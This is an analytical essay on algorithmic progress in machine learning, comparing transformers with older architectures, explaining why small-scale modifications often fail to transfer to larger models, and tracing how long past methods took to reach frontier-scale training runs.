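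Catching up with an older architecture is weak evidence that a new one will bring a large gain at larger scale. Sanderson and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain from results in the 2017 paper that introduced it. The smaller transformer, trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, translated at least as well as an earlier system trained with 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of about 23 times. A larger one, trained with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, did about as well as a group of networks trained with 1.2 × 10^21, a gain of about 52 times. Sanderson and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 20 to 50 times, somewhat below the 77 that Gundlach and colleagues got by extrapolation.

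Josephson argued that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The translation results only partly support this. One H100 could repeat the smaller transformer's training in a little over two hours, and at that scale the new architecture was already far ahead. It used less compute than the systems it beat, so showing that it worked didn't require an unusually large run, although companies did need large runs to get the rest of the gain.

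Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up AI research, objected to Josephson's conclusion, arguing that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Both points are compatible with the transformer's history, and together they suggest that leading labs would quickly recognize a similar architecture if they tested it at all.

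### How far the small experiments can be trusted

Anson Ho, the lead author of the 22,000-fold estimate, wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that he gave quite a bit of weight to the argument that gains can grow with scale, but that Gundlach and colleagues had extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Two curves that separate steadily in models of 20 million parameters might run parallel, or separate faster, in models a thousand times larger. The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study put the total gain above 20,000-fold, though at the somewhat higher level of 10^23 FLOP.

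The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, and nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs since. Gundlach and colleagues accept that a thorough search for better settings could shrink the measured gap or change the slope. But they trained both architectures on passages of only 128 tokens. Transformers seem to make better use of long passages, so the tests may have understated their advantage.

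Results on other architectures and tasks are mixed. In speech recognition, a 2021 study also found that LSTMs were more efficient at the smallest sizes but transformers improved faster with scale. Several earlier studies found that changing the architecture hardly altered the scaling exponent, which supports Gwern's doubts about finding a far better design. The gain from mixture-of-experts models may also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues assigned them a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, both increasing with compute. These two results are hard to reconcile, so the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

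Image recognition shows a similar pattern. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months for 84%, and every 0.7 months for 88%. The paper presented this variation as a weakness of measuring progress at a single threshold. The 0.7-month figure is too extreme to be a plausible long-run rate, but the difference between the other two suggests that stricter targets can show faster progress.

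### Byrnes's explanation of the yearly gains

If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, a measurement can show steady algorithmic progress even when nobody is improving the algorithm. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes imagined that transformers were N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Even if researchers had only trained larger transformers in between, a comparison with LSTMs would show a tenfold gain. Similarly, by Gundlach and colleagues' curves, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient compared with ordinary transformers.

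One commenter doubted that this explains Ho's result. The data include models of different sizes from different years, so a good statistical fit could in principle separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. In practice this is hard, because larger models tended to be newer. Byrnes replied that Ho and colleagues had used a procedure whose result was easy to misunderstand, but that he was not accusing them of a mistake.

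Byrnes's own count of improvements since 2018, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, includes a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for five changes that Gundlach and colleagues had examined, and about 2 for tricks they had not. Multiplied together, these give at most nine, which he rounds up to ten. He first put the total at 3 to 5 and raised it after readers pointed out improvements he had missed. One reader listed more than a dozen methods from recent Chinese models and argued that one of them, an optimizer called Muon, was worth a factor of about two by itself. Byrnes left out methods that let models handle long texts because he did not know how to measure their value.

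Byrnes also questioned a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress was worth about fourfold a year in 2025. He suspects that this includes work to keep chips busy as clusters grow. That work matters, but it mostly prevents a loss. In figures that a reader collected, large training runs used 30% to 55% of their chips' peak speed between 2019 and 2025, with no steady upward trend. Counting this work as algorithmic progress and the additional chips as growth in compute would count part of the same gain twice.

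### Checks on the tenfold figure

Byrnes used nanochat as a check and attributed only a factor of 5 of its 600-fold saving to better learning algorithms. Newer experiments test that part of his breakdown more directly.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined openly published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years. They trained each combination with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored it on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, newer designs and training settings gave a 3.7-fold gain, and newer data gave a 12-fold gain. The newest design and newest data together improved on those of 2019 by only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Progress of threefold a year would have given a 729-fold gain over the same period.

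The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, gives a higher figure. Contestants train a network about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed error as fast as they can on eight H100s. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (March 2026) estimated from the records that efficiency had improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2019 with the data held fixed. That is nearly 30-fold over seven years, three times Byrnes's figure. Gundlach suspects that some of the tricks work only for this benchmark or this model size, and one of the competition's founders has warned that some will not scale. The gains were also slightly larger in small models than in medium ones, whereas the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

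Gundlach also broke down the drop in the cost of training GPT-2, from about $50,000 originally to $672 in 2024. Hardware was about ten times cheaper for the same peak speed, and better data and fewer passes through it had cut the computation about threefold. This leaves a factor of a little over two for better use of the chips, close to the 2.5 that Byrnes had guessed for nanochat. That last factor could be much smaller or larger, because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how the company trained GPT-2.

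These estimates range from about fourfold to thirtyfold, so "about tenfold" is a reasonable summary for small models. It is less certain for large models, for which nobody has published a comparable experiment.

Overall efficiency can improve very quickly while the architecture itself improves slowly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, estimated in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the compute needed to match an existing model's abilities fell 16- to 60-fold each year from 2023 to 2025. But that estimate covers all kinds of progress, including training after the first stage. It also concerns catching up, which is easier when a developer can train a small model on a larger one's output. Ho's own guess is about tenfold a year for all training, with a range of 2 to 50, and he thinks better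 data accounts for much of it.

### Why Byrnes thinks the record supports a jump

Byrnes sees the tenfold figure as evidence in an older dispute about machine learning. The dispute is over whether researchers who know what they are trying to build soon get close to the best that their data and hardware allow, or whether thousands of person-years of improvements, worth several factors of ten in total, remain to be made. Byrnes associates the first view with Christiano, who guessed in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and non-AI software of 2017, could nearly match 2017's machine learning in three years.

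If the transformer was close to its limit soon after its invention, a new paradigm might be too. Only a short final period of research would then remain, as Byrnes expects.

The main weakness of this argument is that efficiency gains measure only part of what model research achieved. Patel and Han think that model research since 2019 mattered mostly because it made larger runs possible. It kept training from breaking down and memory from running out, and neither improvement shows up as a compute saving in a small test. They compare early models to small sailboats and current ones to container ships, which may be no faster but can carry far more. A tenfold efficiency gain therefore doesn't rule out that years of engineering were also necessary, and developers of a new architecture might have to do much of that work before they could use a large cluster.

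The slower rate would also make a sudden jump a sharper break with past progress. A thousandfold gain equals 6.3 years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year, the usual estimate, but about 15 years at 1.6-fold, the speedrun's rate with data held fixed. But the slower rate also supports Greenblatt's argument, because researchers would need about 15 years to close the thousandfold gap he imagines between the first brain-like algorithm and the brain, unless better data, more compute or AI helped them.

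## Why small-scale improvements often fail at large scale

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, but the advantages of most later changes to the transformer have not. Researchers have proposed many modifications that improved small models in their own experiments, but few are used in today's large models. If a new architecture is likely to lose its advantage at larger scale, a company cannot safely run it on a whole data center as soon as a small test succeeds.

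In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Fedus and colleagues at Google investigated why so few modifications to the transformer caught on. They rebuilt more than 40 in a single codebase and compared each with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters. Every model trained on about 34 billion tokens with nearly the same settings. Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement. To rule out programming errors, the team asked the inventors of 12 modifications to check the code. Six replied, and all six said it was correct.

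Five years later, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 19 newer modifications in models with 1.2 billion parameters. Six seemed to help, six hurt, and seven made no difference beyond random variation. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance that at least one useless change will pass by luck. Only two of the six gains passed a stricter threshold that allows for this, and one of those two methods then failed to train at 3 billion parameters. The team chose the modifications to cover different parts of the transformer, so the result doesn't measure how often new ideas succeed in general.

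### Poorly tuned baselines

Researchers often adjust the settings of their own method more carefully than those of the method they compare it with. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much this matters for optimizers, the algorithms that set how each parameter changes at each training step. The inventors of several optimizers had reported that theirs trained models twice as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Wen and colleagues took an AdamW setup that many of these comparisons had used and made it up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate, so a badly chosen learning rate could explain the whole reported gain.

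The team then tuned AdamW and ten rival optimizers separately on models of 130 to 520 million parameters, and used the results to predict good settings for models of 1.2 billion. The best rivals were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Extrapolating to 7 billion parameters, the team predicted that Muon, one of the best rivals, would do slightly worse than AdamW.

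Poorly scaled settings may also explain part of this decline. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how the learning rate and one other setting should change as a model gets wider or deeper. The right rule depends on the optimizer. With the correct rules, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the advantage soon disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters.

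This does not fully explain the earlier result, because Wen and colleagues had also adjusted the settings for each size, and the two teams used different amounts of data per step. But the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2, which makes it less likely that Muon's advantage ends at 7 billion parameters.

Small tuning mistakes matter because, with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in error is equivalent to a difference of about 40% in compute. A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore create an apparent gain or hide a real one.

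### Built-in assumptions

Some architectures learn quickly from little data because their designers built in an assumption about the world. A convolutional network for images first combines each pixel only with its neighbors, so it does not have to learn from examples that nearby pixels tend to belong together. Google's 2020 Vision Transformer lacked this assumption. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when first trained on 300 million. With enough data, a network can learn the useful part of the assumption, along with the exceptions that a fixed design handles badly.

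*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reported that convolutional networks resembled the primate visual system even before training, while networks with weaker built-in assumptions needed much more data to reach the same resemblance. The difference shrank as training data increased.

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 language models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The table shows the error of four of the architectures in predicting text, where lower is better. The Evolved Transformer came from an automated search and includes some convolutions. Lightweight convolution replaces attention with a weighted sum over nearby words. The Performer approximates attention so that computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

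| Approximate parameters | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Lightweight convolution | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–19 million | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.88 |
| 60–80 million | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 2.44 |
| 210–225 million | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.95 | 2.23 |
| 0.7–1 billion | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 2.16 |
| 2–3 billion | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.75 | not tested |

The first three are almost equal at the smallest size, with the Evolved Transformer slightly ahead, but the ordinary transformer is clearly best at the largest. Tripling the size of the convolutional model from 0.7 to 2.3 billion parameters lowered its error by only 0.01. Tay and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so their results show the effect of larger models but not of more data. Even so, a researcher who tested the three designs only at 16 million parameters would have learned almost nothing about which one to scale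 up.

### Lower error without the expected skills

Researchers usually compare architectures by their average error in predicting text, but two models with nearly the same error can differ greatly in what they can do. Zhao and colleagues tested "sigmoid attention," which changes how a model weighs earlier tokens. Normally the weights must add up to one, so raising one lowers the others. Sigmoid attention sets each weight independently. It raised the error by only 2.4%, but the average score on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 48% to 32%.

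Recall over long texts is especially easy to lose, because most words can be predicted from the few sentences before them. Full attention keeps a record of every earlier token and can look any of them up. *Linear attention* instead keeps a summary of fixed size, which it updates with each token. In one simple version, called Lightning Attention, the update is:

S_t = γ × S_(t−1) + v_t × k_tᵀ

S is a square table of numbers that summarizes the text so far. The lists k_t and v_t describe the new token, and γ is a number below one that makes older information fade. If each list has 64 numbers, the table has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, no matter how long the text is. Full attention would store 128 numbers for each token, or about 16 million for a text of 128,000 tokens. The table is 4,000 times smaller, so it must leave out most of the details. Mamba, a well-known alternative to the transformer,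 uses a similar summary, but how fast it fades depends on the text.

Many developers now build *hybrids*, in which some layers use full attention and the rest use a method that needs less computation. The Chinese company MiniMax released one in early 2025 but returned to full attention with its M2 model that October. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, wrote in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but a larger one was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. His team designed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed them, but they still didn't know whether those tests would predict performance at an even larger scale.

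MiniMax also tried a hybrid with a *sliding window*, in which some layers look only at the most recent tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares it with full attention in a model of 230 billion parameters. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the hybrid scored 85.6 and full attention 85.5. Both scored 99 at finding the most common words in a text of 32,000 tokens. Tests on shorter texts alone would have missed the hybrid's weakness at 128,000 tokens, where it scored 72 and full attention scored 90.

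In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest that some hybrids lag early in training because they learn long-range recall more slowly. The researchers trained six kinds of hybrid from scratch, with up to about 100 million parameters excluding the vocabulary. On short texts, the error curves of all six overlapped with that of a full transformer. On long texts, some hybrids began far behind but caught up with more training. When they limited the full-attention layers to about 2,000 tokens, performance on long texts collapsed, while the same limit on the efficient-attention layers had little effect. The full-attention layers were doing nearly all of the long-range recall, and the efficient-attention layers mainly affected how soon the full-attention layers learned it.

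This may explain MiniMax's result, because the company converted a model that already used full attention instead of training a hybrid from the start. Sun thought that early in training the model had formed its methods of looking things up, and that these could hardly change afterwards.

### Instability in larger models

If each layer of a deep network slightly enlarges the numbers passing through it, the growth can build up until the calculation breaks down. HybridNorm, one of the two methods that passed the strict test at 1.2 billion parameters, moves one of the rescaling steps that normally prevent this. It worked well with 24 layers. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which had 28 wider layers, all three training attempts failed within the first 3,500 steps. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of rescaling in that position, which gets worse with depth.

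Two other modifications also failed at 3 billion parameters. The researchers deliberately kept the same settings throughout, so a lower learning rate or another adjustment might have made all three work. Their experiment shows that a combination of design and settings can stop working when a model is only two and a half times larger, but not that the designs themselves cannot scale.

Rounding causes similar trouble. Chips calculate faster when they store each number with fewer bits, but Sun reports that linear attention is much more sensitive to the resulting rounding errors than full attention. MiniMax had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning on its earlier hybrid, M1. Such problems may not be permanent, since Nvidia trained the two larger models of its Nemotron 3 family, which combine Mamba layers with attention, using a four-bit number format (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025)).

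### Slow execution on real chips

An architecture that needs fewer operations can still take longer to run. In tests by Narang and colleagues, the Evolved Transformer used 11% fewer operations per training step than the standard transformer but completed 12% fewer steps per second.

Improvements that work at small scale usually fail at large scale because of the time it takes to move data. An H100 can read only about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second from its main memory, so to reach its peak of about 10^15 operations a second, it has to perform about 300 operations for every byte it reads. Large matrix multiplications, which make up most of a transformer's work, can reach that ratio because they use each number many times. A design that performs only 30 operations per byte can reach at most a tenth of the chip's peak speed. According to Sun, many forms of linear attention are limited by memory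 in this way, even during training.

Design details greatly affect speed and memory use, even among methods whose computation in theory grows in proportion to text length. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) timed several such methods on one Nvidia A800, a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Lightning Attention, in which γ is fixed, ran much faster than methods in which γ depends on the text. The standard Mamba-2 program ran out of memory at 256,000 tokens.

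Serving a model to customers adds further requirements. Companies save the results of processing a conversation to avoid repeating the work for each new message, and they speed up writing by having a small module predict several tokens for the main model to check. Both techniques were developed for full attention. Sun expected linear attention, in theory, to use less compute than full attention once a text reached a few thousand tokens, but said that engineers first had to adapt these techniques to it. He thought all the problems he listed were solvable.

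### Hybrids with hundreds of billions of parameters

Several companies have since scaled hybrids successfully. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a Mamba-attention hybrid from Nvidia with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that a smaller related model, with 31.6 billion parameters, was more accurate than comparable public models across a range of tests. These results show that Mamba layers can work at a large scale, but not how much the layers help, because the competing models also differed in their data and training.

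Sliding windows have recovered too. The Chinese company Xiaomi found that its hybrid matched or beat full attention after a small addition that lets a token attend to nothing when nothing is relevant (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026)). Sun had said this was not the problem at MiniMax, so how each company trained its hybrid may matter more. By May 2026, MiniMax was preparing to move away from full attention again. Its next model, M3, would use sparse attention, which skips most comparisons between tokens (VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*).

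These designs help mostly when running models on long texts. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) cites a test in which Kimi Linear, a hybrid from Moonshot AI, took 1.84 milliseconds to produce each token after a million tokens of text, compared with 11.48 milliseconds for a model with a compact form of full attention. A sixfold speedup helps a company that runs many agents, but it is far from a thousandfold saving in training. None of these large hybrids drops full attention entirely, and the experiments by Qiao and colleagues suggest why.

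### What did transfer

The modifications that helped in the 2021 tests were mostly small changes to one part of the network, such as a better activation function or a simpler way of rescaling. Other helpful ones added parameters or ran more slowly. Several had originated in the codebase the team used for testing, which suggests that success depends partly on how a modification is implemented.

One of the small changes, an activation function called SwiGLU, lowered the final error from 1.838 to 1.789 without slowing training. By 2026, it was part of the standard transformer that Zhao and colleagues compared newer ideas against. Mixture-of-experts designs were a bigger change but also worked at large scale, and both MiniMax and Nvidia use them in their largest models. These successful changes left the training method mostly the same and still relied mainly on large matrix multiplications, which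 existing chips do well.

Small tests can be better at predicting whether a change will help than how much it will help. All seven promising modifications that finished training at 3 billion parameters still beat the standard transformer. But the one that had done best at 1.2 billion parameters came sixth at 3 billion, and a combination whose earlier gain had been too small to distinguish from chance came first.

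A small test can also miss a useful idea. Multi-query attention, which lets several parts of the attention calculation share stored data, showed little visible benefit when researchers tested it in 2019 on small models that had memory to spare. Josephson notes that it became important once models grew large enough for memory to be scarce. In principle, an old paper could contain a much more valuable idea that nobody has tried at sufficient scale. Multi-query attention is only a weak example, because it saves memory but hardly any training compute.

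### How far this applies to a new paradigm

Most of these failures involve gains of less than twofold in a design that thousands of researchers have already tried to improve. A badly tuned baseline can produce a false gain of that size, but neither careless tuning nor chance could explain a new paradigm that needed a thousandth of the compute in a fair small test. The low success rate of transformer modifications is therefore a poor guide to whether such a large gain would be real.

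The practical problems would probably be worse for a new paradigm. MiniMax replaced one component and had to deal with rounding errors, missing software and weaknesses its tests did not detect. A system with a different learning rule would change nearly everything at once. Its developers would not have formulas for adjusting the settings as it grew, and they might not know which skills to test. Much of its computation might also be something other than matrix multiplication, which is what companies bought their chips to do.

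How much these problems would delay a jump depends on how much compute it takes to train a dangerous system. If Byrnes is right that about ten H100s are enough to train a human-level system, the first such system would not need scaling up, and the problems would affect only attempts to make it larger. They matter much more if a dangerous system requires a frontier-scale training run.

Such a lab could increase the size of its runs tenfold at a time and look for failures at each step. With a million H100s at 40% utilization, a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would take about three and a half hours, one of 5 × 10^25 about a day and a half, and one of 5 × 10^26 about two weeks. If everything worked the first time, the lab could be ready to start a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in less than three weeks. That run would take almost five months. Any further delay before starting it would come mostly from working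 out why a smaller run had failed. Sun thinks finding the real problem is often far harder than solving it, but a lab with that many chips could test many possible explanations at once.

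## How long past architectures took to reach the largest training runs

With a million H100s, a lab could in principle take a new architecture from a small test to the start of a frontier-scale run within weeks, but no lab has come close to that pace. The transformer took three years, and earlier designs took about two decades. Researchers spent part of that time waiting for faster chips, which would not be necessary with the chips that exist now. They spent the rest learning how to train the design or persuading somebody to pay for a large run, and a new architecture could face both delays again.

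The table takes its dates from the papers and releases that introduced each method. The compute figures are rough.

| Method | Invention | First convincing result | First very large run | Growth in training compute | Average time per tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | 1989, reading zip codes | 2012, AlexNet | 8-million-fold since 1989 | 40 months |
| LSTM | 1997 | 2009, handwriting contests | 2016, Google Translate | 300-million-fold since 1997 | 27 months |
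| Attention and the transformer | 2014 and 2017 | 2017, translation | 2020, GPT-3 | 14,000-fold since 2017 | 9 months |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1991, modern form 2017 | 2017, translation | 2024, DeepSeek-V3 | 27,000-fold since 2017 | 21 months |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2020, small photographs | 2022, Stable Diffusion | 13,000-fold since 2020 | 6 months |
| State-space models | 2021 | 2023, Mamba | 2025, Nemotron-H | 1,300-fold since 2023 | 5 months |
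| Reasoning models | proposed in 2019 | September 2024, o1 | 2025, Grok 4 | 10-fold from o1 to o3 | 3 to 7 months |

Some of these "very large" runs were well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, and Stable Diffusion used about a fiftieth of the compute used for Google's largest language model of 2022. The methods in those runs either took longer to reach frontier scale than the table shows or have not reached it yet.

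### Two decades of waiting for chips

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network to read handwritten zip codes. The network had about 65,000 connections and was trained on 7,291 images, each seen 23 times. At six operations per connection each time it processed an image, training used about 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP. It took three days on a workstation. During the 1990s, banks began using the network's successors to read checks.

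AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train. The 1989 workstation would have needed some 60,000 years. Two gaming cards of a model released in late 2010 trained it in less than a week. The first cards that were easy to program for such work, from around 2007, had about a fifth of the speed and a quarter of the memory, so a determined team might have trained a similar network a few years earlier. It would also have needed the photographs, and the ImageNet collection appeared only in 2009. Lack of know-how or belief in the approach can therefore explain at most about five of the 23 years between 1989 and 2012. Adoption was quick after the contest, and by mid-2013 Google was using such networks to search its users' photos.

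The LSTM's 19-year delay was split more evenly between a lack of affordable compute and the lack of a method. In one of the original 1997 tests, a network with 93 parameters learned from 853,000 sequences of about 1,000 steps each, using roughly 5 × 10^11 FLOP. Training the English–French system that Google described in 2016 took an estimated 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, according to the 2017 transformer paper. About 570 of the gaming cards used for AlexNet could have done that much arithmetic in six days, at a cost of perhaps $300,000. Google could have afforded this in 2011, but nobody yet knew how to translate with LSTMs. Researchers didn't work out the basic method, in which one network reads the sentence and another writes the translation, until 2014, and Google put it into its product two years later.

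### Designs that could have come earlier

The chips of 2014 could have trained the first transformers. Training the larger model in the 2017 paper that introduced them took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which eight graphics cards from 2014 could have performed in about a month. Attention already existed in 2014 as an addition to recurrent translation networks. For the next three years, researchers lacked the idea of dropping the recurrent part and building the whole network around attention.

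GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Chips were not the main reason for this second three-year wait either, at least at Google. OpenAI estimated that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, published four months after the transformer, had used about half as much compute as GPT-3 later did. The comparison is imperfect, because most of that compute went into games that separate chips could play independently, while engineers had to learn how to synchronize thousands of chips to train GPT-3. They also had to discover, between 2018 and 2020, that a model trained to continue ordinary text would pick up many other skills. Companies had little evidence about what they would get for spending millions of dollars on one language model until OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, a few months before GPT-3.

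Mixture-of-experts took even longer. The 2017 version already had up to 137 billion parameters, placed between LSTM layers. In 2021, Google researchers blamed slow adoption on complexity, the overhead of moving data between chips, and unstable training. Companies gradually solved these engineering problems. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token, and that more than 60% of the frontier models released in 2025 were mixtures of experts. OpenAI has never confirmed outside reports that GPT-4 is one too. If those reports are right, the design reached the frontier in about six years rather than eight.

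Diffusion models are the clearest case of an idea that could have worked much sooner on existing chips. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, then makes new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed this in 2015, but the images were poor. In 2020, Jonathan Ho and colleagues at Berkeley simplified the training goal, used a better network and produced images that rivalled the best of the time. Training their model for small images took about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, which a single gaming card from 2015 could have done in two to three weeks. Few people were working on the method, and nobody had found the right combination of choices.

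Two years later, training Stable Diffusion took roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which companies could rent. Researchers had largely neglected diffusion models for five years, and then the compute used to train them grew 13,000-fold in 26 months. This comes close to the hardware overhang that Byrnes and others worry about. Diffusion models quickly changed commercial illustration, but rival methods were already making recognizable pictures, and outsiders could watch the new models improve in a series of papers.

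### State-space models

Mamba belongs to a family of fixed-summary designs called state-space models. S4, the first to handle very long sequences well, appeared in late 2021, when large stocks of suitable chips already existed. Two years later, Mamba matched transformers in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest of which took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP to train. In 2025, Nvidia trained Nemotron-H, a Mamba hybrid with 56 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. This took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used for Grok 3, which was released around the same time.

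More than three years therefore passed between invention and a run of even that size, and a shortage of chips does not explain the delay. Part of the delay came from a lack of know-how. S4 updated its summary in the same way for every word, and Mamba's designers had to make the update depend on the text and then write a program that ran this quickly on a GPU. Labs also had little incentive to switch, because the gain was mostly on long texts and pure versions were weaker in one respect. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that linear models of up to 8 billion parameters matched transformers on average but retrieved information from their input less reliably. A lab would have more reason to hurry if the gain were thousandfold, so state-space models are better evidence about how long the engineering takes than about how long a lab would hesitate.

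### Reasoning models

The fastest recent case is a training method rather than an architecture. It produces reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer and are usually still transformers. Developers give a finished language model problems with checkable answers, then use reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever led to correct answers.

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, and o1 solved 74%. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes such gains to the new method rather than to a large increase in training compute. The added reinforcement learning stage was cheap at first. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after the o1 preview,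 and Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate of about $1 million for its reinforcement learning. Leading labs often spent tens of millions of dollars on pre-training a single model.

Because reasoning training started with so little compute, labs could scale it up very quickly. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reasoning training as o1. It announced o3 three months after the o1 preview and released it four months after that. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* projected the effect of further jumps like this. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reported that reasoning stages at the time typically took 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, while Grok 3's whole training took more than 10^26. Nvidia, one of the few companies to publish details, had used about 140,000 H100-hours, or 10^23 FLOP, for the reasoning stage of a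 253-billion-parameter model.

The gap closed within months. In July 2025, xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If Epoch AI's total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the model splits evenly, reinforcement learning used 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, at least 250 times the typical amount a few months earlier. This compares different companies, and no developer has published exact figures for both the earlier and later amounts.

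How long a new method takes to catch up with the frontier depends on the size of the gap, G, and on two growth rates. If the method's compute grows by r factors of ten a year and the frontier's by f, the time in years is:

T = log₁₀(G) / (r − f)

Let f and r be the number of tenfold increases per year in training compute for the largest runs overall and for the new architecture's largest runs, respectively. If the largest runs overall grow fivefold a year, f is about 0.7. If the new architecture's runs grow tenfold every three months, r is 4, and a thousandfold gap closes in 11 months. If each tenfold increase takes seven months, the same gap takes three years to close. The ten months from o1 to Grok 4 are near the fast end of this range.

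Such growth has to slow once reinforcement learning uses a large share of a lab's compute. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, also found in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that its returns fall off steeply. In OpenAI's published results, the same gain took either 100 times more compute when running the model or about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord concluded that the early gains depended on the very low starting point and that further increases of that kind would soon be impractical.

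The rapid phase also began years after OpenAI had the idea. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop o1 at OpenAI, has said that Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told the whole company in early 2019 that the plan was to train a huge model on all available data and then apply reinforcement learning. Xu Chao writes in *Human Researchers Have Two Years Left*, an article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, that Tworek started thinking about how to do this with GPT-3 as soon as its training began. Tworek credits the success to years of groundwork and to a decision by research leaders such as Jakub Pachocki to commit compute at the key moment.

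Some of those five and a half years were spent waiting for enough chips to train a more capable model. Reinforcement learning can strengthen correct reasoning only if the model sometimes produces it, and early language models rarely did so on hard problems. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, two years before o1. In those two years, the obstacles were mainly a lack of know-how and of belief in the method, even though OpenAI had planned it and owned one of the world's largest clusters.

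Reasoning models are a mixed precedent for Byrnes's scenario. They show that labs can move a promising method from a small fraction of their compute to a large one in under a year, when the chips and surrounding software exist. Rivals copied the method within months, so secrecy gave OpenAI only a short lead. But the method reused what the labs had learned about transformers, and scaling it up did not produce superintelligence. In 2024, Tworek thought large-scale reinforcement learning might produce AGI in 2025. He later decided that today's models lack the more basic ability to keep learning after release.

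### Tworek's company and the Mobius architecture

Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 and founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead pre-training for Google's Gemini models. They want to build an architecture that learns from its users while in use. Axios (2026) reported in August that the company was seeking to raise up to $500 million. The company has so far announced its aims but no tested design.

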